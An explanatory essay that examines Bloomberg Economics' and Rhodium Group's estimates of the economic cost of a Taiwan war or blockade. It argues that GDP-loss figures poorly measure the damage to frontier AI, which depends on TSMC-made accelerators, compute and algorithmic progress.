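# Why GDP-loss estimates of a Taiwan war say little about frontier AI

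## Taiwan, chips and what frontier AI needs

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims as its territory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips that train and run AI models, along with processors for phones, cars and many other products. A conflict over the island would therefore disrupt many industries at once. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about 10 percent of world GDP in its first year, and a blockade of the island about 5 percent.

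Such totals are now the usual way to convey how bad a Taiwan crisis would be. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares Bloomberg's blockade figure with the 2008–09 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports that Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan (in effect the US embassy), said in September 2026 that a conflict could cost more than World War II.

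Missing chips account for a good part of these losses, but the totals don't measure the damage to AI. An estimate of 10 percent of world GDP adds up losses across everything people produce in one year. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. It depends on a handful of inputs, and its progress builds up over many years.

### What a percentage of GDP measures

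Gross domestic product is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a year. A good or service is final if its buyer uses it instead of building it into something else for sale. *Gross Domestic Product*, Callen's explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a loaf of bread, which is final, and the flour in it, which is an intermediate input. To avoid counting the flour twice, statisticians can add up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it paid for its inputs. If a miller who buys nothing sells flour for one dollar, and a baker turns it into a loaf that sells for three, the miller has added one dollar of value and the baker two, which together equal the price of the loaf.

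Two features of this accounting matter for AI. First, GDP counts every dollar equally, so losing a billion dollars of restaurant meals lowers it as much as losing a billion dollars of AI processors, whatever else depends on them. Second, GDP measures each year's output separately, and it is "gross" because, as Callen explains, it doesn't subtract wear and tear on buildings and machines. A chip factory that burns down therefore lowers GDP only through the output it would have produced, and an estimate that stops after twelve months leaves out everything the factory would have made after that.

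A GDP loss, in the estimates at issue here, is a gap between two versions of the same year:

GDP loss = (output expected without the crisis − output in the crisis) ÷ output expected without the crisis

This is easy to confuse with a fall from one year to the next. If world output is 100 this year and would normally grow by 3.4 percent, the average Callen reports for the years from 2012, then next year's expected output is 103.4. A 10 percent loss from that level leaves about 93, which is 7 percent below this year's output. A 5 percent loss leaves about 98, less than 2 percent below. In 2009, at the height of the financial crisis, measured world output shrank by only 0.15 percent, and the damage is clear only when output is compared with the growth people had expected.

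The estimates also rest on two simplified scenarios. In the blockade scenario, China cuts Taiwan off from trade for a year and no US–China war follows. In the war scenario, China invades, the United States fights, and economists count the effects over one year. They use a year for convenience. Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible, and expects that a blockade would be broken or lifted well before a year had passed. The world loses Taiwan's chips in both scenarios. The war also stops all trade between the United States and China, disrupts ports across East Asia, and causes a bigger financial shock and further chip shortages elsewhere.

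### Why so many chips come from one company

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Morris Chang founded in 1987, pioneered this as a standalone business. According to TSMC's *Company Profile*, the company makes only its customers' products. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Its share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

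Some of those customers design AI accelerators, the chips built to train and run AI models. Nvidia is the best known, and Google, Amazon and AMD also have their own designs. They leave the manufacturing to TSMC because it is very hard. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes fabrication at a scale approaching that of individual atoms, with know-how that designers prefer to buy rather than replicate. Keeping that technology ahead of competitors is also expensive. TSMC spent 6.5 percent of its 2025 revenue on research and development, a cost that a foundry can spread over hundreds of customers but a single designer would have to cover alone. A foundry with no products of its own is also safer to trust with a secret design than a rival chipmaker.

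The arrangement allowed companies without factories to flourish, but it also left nearly all of them dependent on TSMC. Epoch AI finds that almost all the world's AI accelerators pass through TSMC, whoever designs or uses them. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US export controls and builds its accelerators through a separate supply chain. It accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. TSMC lists eleven wafer fabs (the factories that etch circuits onto discs of silicon) in Taiwan, two in the United States, two in China and one in Japan, with another under construction in Germany. Fab counts are a crude guide to where accelerators could still come from, because plants differ in size and in what they can make, and because a finished accelerator also needs packaging and special memory.

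Customers also cannot easily move their orders to another supplier. According to Chatham House, chips, unlike oil and gas, are hard to stockpile or substitute for one another, and a buyer who changes supplier may have to rework software and repeat certification.

### What goes into frontier AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three key inputs to frontier AI: computing power ("compute"), algorithmic techniques and data. A Taiwan crisis would leave data more or less unaffected. Compute requires accelerators, buildings to house them and electricity to run them, as well as money to pay for it all and people who know how to use it. A crisis could plausibly affect any of these five inputs.

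Accelerators are the most exposed. Deliveries of new ones would fall sharply, but those already installed outside the war zone would keep working, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States. However, the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so developers who only kept what they had would fall further behind their plans each quarter. They might also take a larger share of existing compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which leaves a lot that could in principle move from other uses to frontier work.

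Electricity and data centers are mostly local. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centers had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. A crisis in East Asia would not shut down these data centers. It could delay new ones, since Bloomberg Economics expects a chip shortage to directly hurt makers of electrical equipment, among other industries. But if accelerators stopped arriving, the delay might hardly matter, because there would be few to install in the new buildings.

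A war could shrink or increase funding for frontier AI. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, and much of the money comes from investors who expect large future profits. Bloomberg Economics warns that with Taiwan's fabs offline, a market crash and a slump in investment could add to the losses in its model. But governments might decide during a war that they want more AI, and pay for it.

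Researchers would mostly keep their jobs and their knowledge, but a government at war might move some of them into military work. The rest would have fewer chips to test their ideas on.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less computing power. It seems to be the input that a blockade could not cut off, since ideas do not have to be shipped. It is also fast. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. If that pace held without any new chips, AI would keep improving quickly through a crisis.

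It might not hold, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Research and development already takes up most of AI companies' compute spending, according to the same report. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, so a compute slowdown slows algorithmic progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as models grow, which suggests that some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from bigger computers.

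Experts disagree on how much compute and algorithms have each contributed to AI progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) credits advances at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms the larger role in recent years but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These positions are closer than they seem, because algorithms can account for most of the gains and still depend on a growing supply of chips for testing them.

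What a shortage does depends on how well the other inputs can stand in for the missing one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes through labor, experimental compute and training compute in turn and finds that each could hold back the rest if the inputs are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. At the extreme the scarcest necessary input alone sets the pace, and economists call it the binding constraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works with a milder formula that he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

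software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute in this formula halves and the number of researchers stays the same, progress continues at 0.5^0.45, or about 73 percent, of its former pace. If researchers and compute had to be used in fixed proportions, like bus drivers and buses, the pace would drop to 50 percent. Neither number is a forecast for Taiwan. But both come from multiplying or matching inputs, while GDP comes from adding up outputs, so there is no reason to expect the percentage slowdown in AI progress to be similar to the percentage loss in GDP.

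### Mismatches of size and of order

Comparing the two kinds of damage requires a definition of harm to AI as explicit as the one for GDP. A natural definition is delay, meaning how much later models reach a given level of capability than they would have without the crisis. Researchers measure capability in several ways, none of them in dollars. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale. Kaplan has published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training.

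A larger GDP loss may go with a larger AI slowdown, but GDP estimates don't show how large that slowdown would be. A blockade that cut world GDP by 5 percent might stop most deliveries of new accelerators for as long as it lasted, so the GDP figure would understate the disruption to AI. GDP figures can also overstate it. Much of the GDP loss in a war would come from lost trade and idle car plants, while models could keep improving for a while on the chips already installed. Points of GDP therefore can't be converted into months of AI delay at a fixed rate. The GDP estimates might still rank the scenarios correctly, with the war worse for AI than the blockade.

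A stronger claim is that one scenario can reduce GDP more than another yet slow AI less. Examples are easy to invent if any scenario is allowed. If the United States and China stopped trading with each other while Taiwan's fabs kept running and exporting, the GDP loss could be very large and the loss of accelerators small. An earthquake that wrecked a few of TSMC's most advanced plants could reduce GDP less but cut the supply of accelerators more.

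A reversal is harder to get between the war and the blockade in the published estimates, because the war includes the loss of Taiwan's chips and adds further damage, some of which would also reach AI. AI would fare better in the war only if something more than offset that extra damage. Most likely, governments would have to reserve chips and money for AI once fighting began, or investors who fled a long blockade would have to come back for a war economy. Either is possible but would be difficult, especially if the fighting destroyed the fabs. Bloomberg Economics expects that exports might take months to restart after a blockade that left the fabs intact. Replacing a ruined fab would take far longer, and most of that delay to AI would fall after the single year that the GDP figures cover.

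## How Bloomberg Economics estimates the cost of a war or a blockade

The GDP figures quoted for a Taiwan crisis mostly come from Bloomberg Economics, the research group of the financial news and data company Bloomberg. It released its current full set on February 10, 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Its economists considered five scenarios for the next five years: a war, a blockade, a further rise in tensions, no change, and a lasting peace between Taiwan and China. They think rising tensions are the most likely, and give both a war and a full blockade a low probability. The 10 percent figure is therefore their estimate of what a war would cost if one happened.

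Bloomberg Economics estimates losses against expected GDP from missing chips, disrupted trade and a shock to financial markets. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) correctly charts an earlier version of the figures as deviations from the pre-crisis trend, but calls them "contractions" in the text.

### From missing chips to missing output

The chip channel starts from Taiwan's share of world manufacturing capacity in 2024, which was 62 percent for cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. (Logic chips process data, while memory chips store it. AI accelerators are built around cutting-edge logic, and cars rely mostly on older kinds.) In both main scenarios, the world loses all of Taiwan's capacity. A blockade stops Taiwan from exporting chips and importing the materials to make more. In a war, strikes on nearby military targets might damage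 the fabs, cyberattacks could cut their power and water, and engineers might not come to work.

Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war also reduces the supply of chips made outside Taiwan. China stops exporting its chips, which removes another 32 percent of the world's capacity for older chips. Chipmakers in other countries run short of Taiwanese materials and packaging, and have trouble shipping the chips they still make.

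Next, the economists assume that industries that use chips cut their output in line with the fall in chip supply. In a blockade, production falls by 60 percent for advanced electronics such as smartphones and by 30 percent in sectors that use older chips, such as cars and home electronics. In a war, production outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent in the sectors that use older chips. China keeps the chips it no longer exports, so its manufacturers face a shortfall of only 30 percent.

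The 75 percent figure implies a lot of damage outside Taiwan. Without Taiwan, 38 percent of cutting-edge capacity remains, so if supply falls to 25 percent, chipmakers elsewhere must have lost about a third of their own advanced production or the means to deliver it.

Much of the final result depends on the assumption that output falls in proportion to the supply of chips. The economists defend it by citing the "golden screw", supply-chain jargon for a part without which production stops. But losing such a part can cut output by much more than a proportional amount, or by less. Suppose Taiwan makes 30 percent of the chips that carmakers use. If those chips all go into the same 30 percent of cars, carmakers lose 30 percent of their output. If every car contains one Taiwanese chip that nobody else makes, they lose all of it. If another supplier can make a replacement, or engineers can design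 the chip out of the car, they may lose very little.

The economists calculated the bad end of this range. If production stopped completely in every sector that uses chips, the world's loss in a war would exceed 15 percent instead of 9.6. The January 2024 version, reprinted in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, gave 14 percent instead of 10.2 under the same assumption. They published no matching figure for the good end, where stockpiles and workarounds reduce the loss.

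The evidence is mixed on which end is closer. Chatham House considers chips hard to stockpile or substitute, which counts against the good end. But Bloomberg's own industry analysts, who looked at particular products for the February report, found some room for substitution. They expect PC revenue to fall by 30 to 40 percent, because Intel supplies more than 70 percent of PC processors and might fill part of the gap. They expect smartphone sales to fall by as much as 80 percent. The GDP model presumably counts both PCs and phones as advanced electronics and cuts their output by 75 percent. Scarce PCs would sell for more, so revenue would fall less than output, but the difference between the two PC estimates is still large. AI accelerators fall under the same 75 percent average, although their supply could shrink much further.

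### How the shortage spreads to other industries

The shortage directly hits five groups of manufacturers:

- carmakers and other producers of road vehicles and trailers
- producers of other means of transport, such as ships and aircraft
- makers of computers, electronics and optical goods
- machinery makers
- makers of electrical equipment

Together they produce 5.3 percent of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion a year. (The world's total loss in a blockade also happens to be 5.3 percent, but the two numbers are unrelated.)

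An industry's direct effect on GDP is its share of value added multiplied by the cut in its output. An industry that produces 1 percent of GDP and cuts its output by 30 percent lowers GDP by 0.3 percent. The five groups produce 5.3 percent of world GDP, so even if all of them cut output by 75 percent everywhere, the direct loss would be 0.75 × 5.3, or about 4 percent of world GDP. More than half of the 9.6 percent loss must therefore come from spillovers to other industries, from trade and from finance.

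Bloomberg Economics estimates the spillovers with input–output tables from the OECD, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose carmakers spend ten cents on metal for every dollar of cars they sell. If car sales fall by $100 billion, metal producers lose $10 billion. They then buy less ore and electricity, the mines and power companies cut their own purchases, and so on in ever smaller rounds. In the textbook version of this calculation, the rounds add up to

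total loss of output = d + Ad + A²d + … = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here d lists each industry's lost sales to final buyers, A is the table of purchases per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. Lost GDP is the value-added part of each industry's lost output. Bloomberg Economics gives the example of cars and metal but no equations, so its exact procedure may differ.

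These spillovers seem large. In the extreme case, the world's loss is at least 5.4 percentage points above the main war estimate. The five groups produce only 5.3 percent of value added, and the main estimate already includes a loss of at least 30 percent of their production. So at most 3.7 points of the increase can come from the five groups themselves, and the rest must come from other industries.

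The example of cars and metal shows how a stalled industry affects its suppliers. The economists describe no equivalent effect on customers, such as a delivery company that cannot replace its vans. An AI developer that cannot get accelerators is in the same position. The tables also date from 2022, before most of the AI boom, so at most they reflect the much smaller AI industry of that year.

### Trade, tariffs and ports

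Bloomberg Economics assumes that the United States and China stop trading with each other if they are fighting. US allies, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, impose 50 percent tariffs on China. In a blockade, the United States and China impose 50 percent tariffs on each other, and the allies impose 25 percent tariffs on China. With heightened tensions, the US and Chinese tariffs are 25 percent and the allies' are 5 percent. China retaliates in proportion.

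The tariffs stand in for the financial sanctions, export bans and investment limits that governments would probably also use, which are harder to put into a trade model. This may be good enough for many goods, because anything that makes trade more expensive reduces it. It works less well for a product with only one source. Buyers who badly need the product will pay the higher price under a 50 percent tariff, but an export ban would leave them unable to buy it.

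The war scenario also reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. To work out which trade this disrupts, the economists use a shipping model by Verschuur, Koks and Hall that covers 1,380 ports, 11 industries and about 200 countries or regions. It estimates what share of each trade flow leaves from, arrives at or changes ships in a given port. A cargo of clothes from Bangladesh to California that changes ships in Singapore could therefore count as disrupted, even though it starts and ends its journey outside the war zone.

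Lost exports reduce production in the exporting country. Adding this loss to the effect of missing chips could count the same loss twice in a chip-using industry, because a carmaker that cannot build a car also has no car to export. The economists avoid this by keeping only the larger of the two shocks for each industry. If missing chips would cut an industry's output by 65 percent and lost export markets would cut it by 20 percent, they count only the 65 percent. If the two shocks were independent, so that the industry also lost 20 percent of the output it could still produce, the remaining output would be 0.35 × 0.80, or 28 percent, and the cut would be 72 percent. The rule therefore tends to produce a lower estimate.

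It also means that nobody can divide the 9.6 percent neatly into a share for chips and a share for trade. In an industry that has already lost 65 percent of its output to the chip shortage, the trade war adds to the loss only if it would have done more damage by itself. The economists attribute most of the blockade's cost to chips, and in 2024 they called missing chips the biggest hit for the world in general, but both claims cover phones, cars and machinery as well as AI.

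### The financial shock

Bloomberg Economics represents market panic with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next month. The VIX jumps by five standard deviations in the war scenario and two in the blockade scenario, where a standard deviation is the typical size of its movements.

The economists then estimate what this does to GDP with a global vector autoregression. This is a statistical model in which each country's output, share prices and other variables depend on their own recent values and on those of other countries. With a single lag, it has the form

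y(t) = B · y(t − 1) + shock(t)

where y lists all the variables and B holds coefficients estimated from past data. There are many coefficients and not much history, so the model is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from prior guesses and lets the data adjust them. The economists feed in the jump in the VIX and follow its effects forward. In a linear model of this kind, a jump of five standard deviations does exactly two and a half times as much damage as a jump of two. Real panics may not work like that, especially if they bankrupt large lenders or investors.

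The shock is also modest. The economists compare its size, five standard deviations, with the jump in the VIX after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The index stayed below 40 all that year, but went above 80 in both 2008 and 2020. A war between the world's two largest economies would probably frighten investors more than the invasion of Ukraine did. The economists acknowledge that the shock could be larger than their model implies, because markets have bet so heavily on AI. In February 2026, TSMC's ten largest customers were together worth $14 trillion on the stock market. Two years earlier, according to The Day, its twenty largest were worth about $7.4 trillion.

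### Results by scenario and country

Bloomberg Economics reports the following losses for the first year, in percent of GDP:

| | War | Blockade | Heightened tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| United States | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| China | 11 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| Taiwan | 40 (assumed) | 12.5 | – |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost the world $10.6 trillion. If that is 9.6 percent of world GDP, the economists expected GDP of about $110 trillion without a crisis. On that baseline, a blockade would cost about $5.9 trillion.

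The economists based Taiwan's 40 percent loss in a war on losses in other modern wars, not on their model. This matters a great deal for Taiwan's estimate but hardly affects the world total, because Taiwan produces less than 1 percent of world GDP, so losing 40 percent of its output would directly reduce world GDP by less than 0.4 percent. The 12.5 percent loss in a blockade looks low for an island that depends on imported energy and would lose its trade for a year, and the economists don't explain why it isn't higher.

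Among the other countries in the war scenario, South Korea loses 23 percent of its GDP, Japan 14.7, the European Union 10.9, India 8 and the United Kingdom 6.1. The United States loses less than most because it is far from the fighting and relies less on manufacturing and on Asian ports. But it has most of the leading AI companies and most of the world's AI compute, so its relatively small GDP loss could make the risk to frontier AI look smaller than it is.

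### Why the war estimate keeps falling

The first version of these estimates appeared on January 9, 2024. Teer (2024), in *Preventing war in East Asia*, cites it under its original title, "Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan". People still quote it alongside the newer version. Each pair of numbers below gives the figure for a blockade first and a war second, both in percent.

| | January 2024 | February 2026 |
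|---|---|---|
| Year of the industry data | 2018 | 2022 |
| Cut in advanced electronics | 60 / 85 | 60 / 75 |
| Cut in other chip-using sectors | 35 / 62 | 30 / 65 |
| Loss of GDP, world | 5 / 10.2 | 5.3 / 9.6 |
| Loss of GDP, United States | 3.3 / 6.7 | 3.2 / 6.6 |
| Loss of GDP, China | 8.9 / 16.7 | 8.9 / 11 |
| World loss in a war if all chip-using production stops | 14 | over 15 |

For February 2026, the war cuts in the second and third rows apply outside China.

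Bloomberg Economics doesn't explain why the total for a war fell from 10.2 to 9.6 percent, but most of the change seems to come from China. China produces roughly a sixth of world GDP, so lowering its loss by 5.7 points lowers the world's by nearly 1 point, which is more than the whole revision. China's loss probably fell because the economists changed their assumption about Chinese chips. In 2024, according to The Day, they treated these chips as lost, along with output from Japan and South Korea. In 2026 they assumed that China stops exporting its chips and that its own factories get to use them. This would also help explain why the extreme case got worse while the main estimate improved. If Chinese industry keeps 70 percent of its chips in the main estimate, it has more to lose when all production stops.

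The change in the blockade estimate is harder to explain. The estimate rose slightly, even though the economists assumed a smaller cut in sectors that use older chips and the share of world value added from chip-using industries fell from 5.6 to 5.3 percent. Unless the increase is mostly rounding, something else must have caused it, possibly a new method for modeling trade. In 2024 the economists used a World Trade Organization model in which prices adjust and buyers can switch to other suppliers. In 2026 they traced lost exports directly to lost production, which leaves less room for adjustment and would normally produce larger loss estimates.

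A lower estimate for a war appeared in June 2026. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports new research from Bloomberg Economics in which world GDP falls by "more than 8 percent", Germany's GDP falls by about 14 percent, and the EU loses about $2 trillion. The EU figure is a loss of GDP, whereas the well-known $2 trillion estimate for a blockade from the research firm Rhodium Group measures activity at risk. Newtalk's *台海若戰歐先重傷！彭博警告「危險盲點」* (2026), a Taiwanese account of Leonard's article, repeats the 8 percent figure. Neither article explains why the estimate changed.

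According to Leonard, Germany's loss is roughly twice that of the United States or China, which puts the US and Chinese losses at about 7 percent each. That is close to February's 6.6 percent for the United States but well below its 11 percent for China. The EU's loss of $2 trillion is about a tenth of its economy, also close to February's figure. So China again accounts for much of the visible change, perhaps 0.7 points of the world total, and the rest must come from other countries. Leonard attributes Germany's exposure partly to its need for Chinese rare earths, which the February estimate left out. If the economists have since added rare earths, that would have raised the world's loss, so some other change must have lowered it by more.

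The February estimate is the most recent one with a published method, and "about 10 percent" is still a fair summary of it. A drop from 10.2 to a little over 8 percent is also small compared with the uncertainty. The economists warned in 2024 that much of the result depends on their assumptions.

At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly ninefold between January 2024 and June 2026, and nearly all of it still came through TSMC. The falling estimate therefore doesn't mean that AI has become less exposed.

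### What the economists leave out

Bloomberg Economics acknowledges several omissions, two of which make its estimates for the United States too low. The estimates leave out shortages of critical minerals, magnets and similar products, which come largely from China and which China would probably stop exporting at once. The financial model also leaves out a crash specific to AI shares and a slump in AI investment, and the economists say that either could add to the US loss.

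The war scenario also assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, that neither side strikes the other's homeland, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. The economists see a significant risk of escalation on each point. They also assume that the United States fights, though they say this isn't certain. Without American help, they expect China to overwhelm Taiwan quickly, but they publish no estimate for that outcome. A quick Chinese victory might reduce world GDP much less than a long war would, but it could leave the fabs under Chinese control.

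In the most optimistic scenario, Taiwan and China make peace, trade between them grows, and both economies and the United States gain a little GDP. Bloomberg Economics didn't model full unification, but notes that if China took over Taiwan's chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. These controls now restrict what China can buy, so US companies might still get their accelerators. But TSMC needs American technology and equipment, so the controls could also slow its most advanced production. GDP could then rise slightly while the supply of AI chips became less secure.

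Other omissions could make the estimated loss too high. China would probably spend more on its military during a war, which would support its GDP, and companies might find more replacements for Taiwanese chips than a proportional cut allows. It is hard to say whether the omissions cancel out. Those that would increase the loss include nuclear war, so the worst outcomes are much further from the published estimate than the best ones.

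### What the one-year assumption does

The blockade estimate is probably too high because it counts a full year of disruption, and the economists expect a blockade to end sooner. Suppose a blockade lasts three months, the fabs survive but need another three months to resume exports, and stocks of chips cover the first month. Manufacturers then face a shortage for about five months. If losses are proportional to time, the world loses 5/12 of 5.3 percent, or about 2.2 percent of a year's GDP. Factories would later recover some of that loss by filling backlogged orders.

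In a short war, though, the chip shortage can outlast the fighting. Ports might reopen after a few months, so assuming a full year of disrupted shipping probably overstates the shipping loss. But if the war destroys the fabs, the world goes without their chips for all of the first two years, and probably in the third, however soon a ceasefire comes. The 9.6 percent figure excludes losses after the first year.

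## What Rhodium Group's two trillion dollars counts

Discussions of a Taiwan crisis also often cite a figure of two trillion dollars, which comes from Rhodium Group. The China research firm's December 2022 note, *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, estimates that a blockade stopping all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk.

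Activity at risk is the yearly value of the sales, trade or investment that a crisis could disrupt. Some of it would go ahead anyway, late or by another route, and some isn't part of GDP. The researchers write that they "do not purport to estimate GDP losses". They estimate the activity at risk at the start of a blockade, as a yearly rate, and don't predict what happens next.

### How the total adds up

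Rhodium Group gives amounts for three main kinds of activity:

| Activity at risk | Billions of dollars a year | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in industries that use TSMC's chips | up to 1,600 | revenue |
| Taiwan's other trade | 565 | value added |
| China's trade, if banks stop financing it | over 270 | value of goods traded |

These add up to about $2.4 trillion, though the sum mixes three different units.

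The $1.6 trillion rests on a simple rule, which the researchers give in a footnote:

revenue at risk = an industry's yearly revenue × the share of its chips that TSMC makes

Rhodium Group cites estimates that TSMC makes 70 percent of the world's smartphone chipsets and 35 percent of its automotive microcontrollers, the small chips that run things like brakes and windows. If Rhodium used those shares, it counted $70 of every $100 of phone sales as at risk, and $35 of every $100 of car sales. The $1.6 trillion also seems to cover PCs and servers, but Rhodium publishes no breakdown by industry, so it is impossible to tell how much of the total is cars.

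Bloomberg's economists make nearly the same assumption, and it is just as uncertain here. The result also depends on which chips one counts. Industry analysts who contributed to the Bloomberg Economics report estimate that Taiwan meets about 18 percent of carmakers' chip needs. Using that figure instead of 35 percent would roughly halve the car part of the total. But the rule covers only TSMC, and other Taiwanese foundries such as UMC and PSMC also make many of the older chips used in cars and industrial equipment.

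Analysts used a similar measure during the chip shortage of 2021. AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) forecast that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue. That is about $27,000 per vehicle, the price of a whole car, though the missing chips cost far less.

AI developers are not a separate item in the $1.6 trillion. Rhodium Group published the note two weeks after ChatGPT's release and never mentions AI in it. The researchers do say that TSMC dominates the production of graphics processors for PCs and servers, so sales of AI servers may be a small part of the count. Companies that use those servers belong among the second-order effects, along with e-commerce, logistics and ride-hailing. The researchers expect these effects to add trillions of dollars but leave them out of the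 total. Even if they had counted AI developers separately, they might have found little revenue at risk. At the start of a blockade, developers could keep selling access to models that run on chips they already had, and the damage would appear later, in the models they couldn't train.

The $565 billion covers Taiwan's trade in everything except electronics and motor vehicles, which Rhodium excludes to avoid counting them twice. Other countries earn $373 billion of it by exporting to Taiwan, and Taiwan earns $192 billion from its own exports. Both amounts are value added, so this is the part of the total that comes closest to GDP. The $192 billion is about a quarter of Taiwan's 2021 GDP, which was a little under $800 billion. This is another reason to think Bloomberg's estimate of a 12.5 percent loss for Taiwan in a blockade is too low, even if exporters could sell some of their goods at home.

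The last item concerns trade finance, the short-term loans that many importers and exporters need while goods are in transit. The researchers expect banks to lend less to Chinese companies for fear of sanctions, making these loans at least as scarce as in the 2008–09 financial crisis. Scarce trade finance caused almost a fifth of the fall in world trade then. The researchers don't show how they get from there to $270 billion, but they may have applied the same loss to China's trade. World trade fell by about a fifth in dollar terms in 2009, so scarce trade finance would account for a fall of about 4 percent. China's yearly trade is $6.8 trillion, according to Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, and 4 percent of that is about $270 billion.

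Foreign investors also own more than $1 trillion of bonds and shares in mainland China, and Rhodium expects many of them to sell. It evidently leaves these holdings out of its total, which would otherwise be well above $3 trillion. Leaving them out seems right, because a fall in share prices reduces wealth but is not itself a loss of output.

### Why $100 of sales is not $100 of GDP

Suppose a company assembles a device that sells for $100. It buys $70 of parts, including one $2 chip from Taiwan. Without the chip it can't finish the device, so $100 of sales is at risk.

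The effect on GDP depends on the companies that make the other $68 of parts. If they keep producing, for other customers or for stock, the world loses only the assembler's $30 of value added and the $2 chip. (Statisticians count parts that go into storage as output.) If the parts makers stop too, the world loses the full $100. In general,

GDP loss = $32 + $68 × (share of the other parts' production that stops)

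If a fifth of that production stops, the loss is about $46. If the chip arrives late but the assembler catches up by the end of the year, the year's loss is close to zero. The sales at risk are $100 in every case.

Adding up revenues also counts some output twice, which GDP avoids. The parts makers' $70 of sales and the assembler's $100 add up to $170 for a device worth $100. BEA, the US agency that compiles the national accounts, publishes the total of all such sales as gross output. According to *What is Gross Output?*, it was $41.8 trillion in the third quarter of 2021, when US GDP was $23.2 trillion (both at yearly rates). No fixed ratio converts one into the other in a crisis, because the same lost sale can remove very different amounts of GDP, as the example shows.

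Rhodium's $2.4 trillion is about 2.4 percent of 2022 world GDP, which was about $100 trillion, but that share is not comparable to the 5.3 percent that Bloomberg's economists estimate for a blockade. Bloomberg's estimate includes tariffs, a financial shock and spillovers to other industries over a full year. Rhodium excludes sanctions, military action and second-order effects, and does not count actual losses over any period.

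The two calculations cover different sets of industries. In the Bloomberg Economics model, five groups of manufacturers produce almost $6 trillion of value added, and a blockade cuts their output by at least 30 percent, a direct loss of nearly $1.8 trillion. This exceeds Rhodium's $1.6 trillion, even though Rhodium counts revenue, which is normally much larger than an industry's value added. The main reason is probably that Bloomberg includes all machinery, electrical equipment, ships and aircraft, whereas Rhodium seems to count only a few product markets.

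Rhodium Group calls its $2 trillion total a minimum, which is probably true of the economic activity at risk but not of lost GDP. If a blockade ended within a few weeks, factories could draw on their inventories and make up lost production afterward, so the world might lose much less than $2 trillion.

### Other published figures

A month before the public note, investingLive's *US says conflict & a Chinese blockade of Taiwan...* (2022) reported that the US State Department had shared with its allies a Rhodium estimate of $2.5 trillion in "economic losses". The three public items add up to almost the same amount, so the $2.5 trillion probably comes from much the same calculation. If it does, "losses" is the wrong word. Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion* describes the public figure correctly in the article but calls it a cost in the headline.

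In 2023, Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group looked at a different event, in which the G7 countries respond to a Taiwan crisis by cutting China's central bank and four largest commercial banks off from the dollar system. They estimate that this would put about $3 trillion of trade and investment flows at risk. Their method is again proportional: they assume that the four commercial banks handle the same share of China's cross-border payments as they hold of its banks' foreign assets. The inputs they publish reproduce the total:

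- The four banks hold $586 billion of the banking sector's $1.5 trillion in foreign assets, or 39 percent.
- China's yearly trade of $6.8 trillion, plus about $1.1 trillion of investment and repatriated income, makes $7.9 trillion.
- 39 percent of $7.9 trillion is $3.1 trillion.

They expect much of this trade to resume eventually, as importers and exporters move to other banks. Magnier nevertheless reported the $3 trillion in the South China Morning Post as a "toll" on the global economy. The calculation has no AI component, since a payment for AI accelerators is counted the same way as a payment for shoes.

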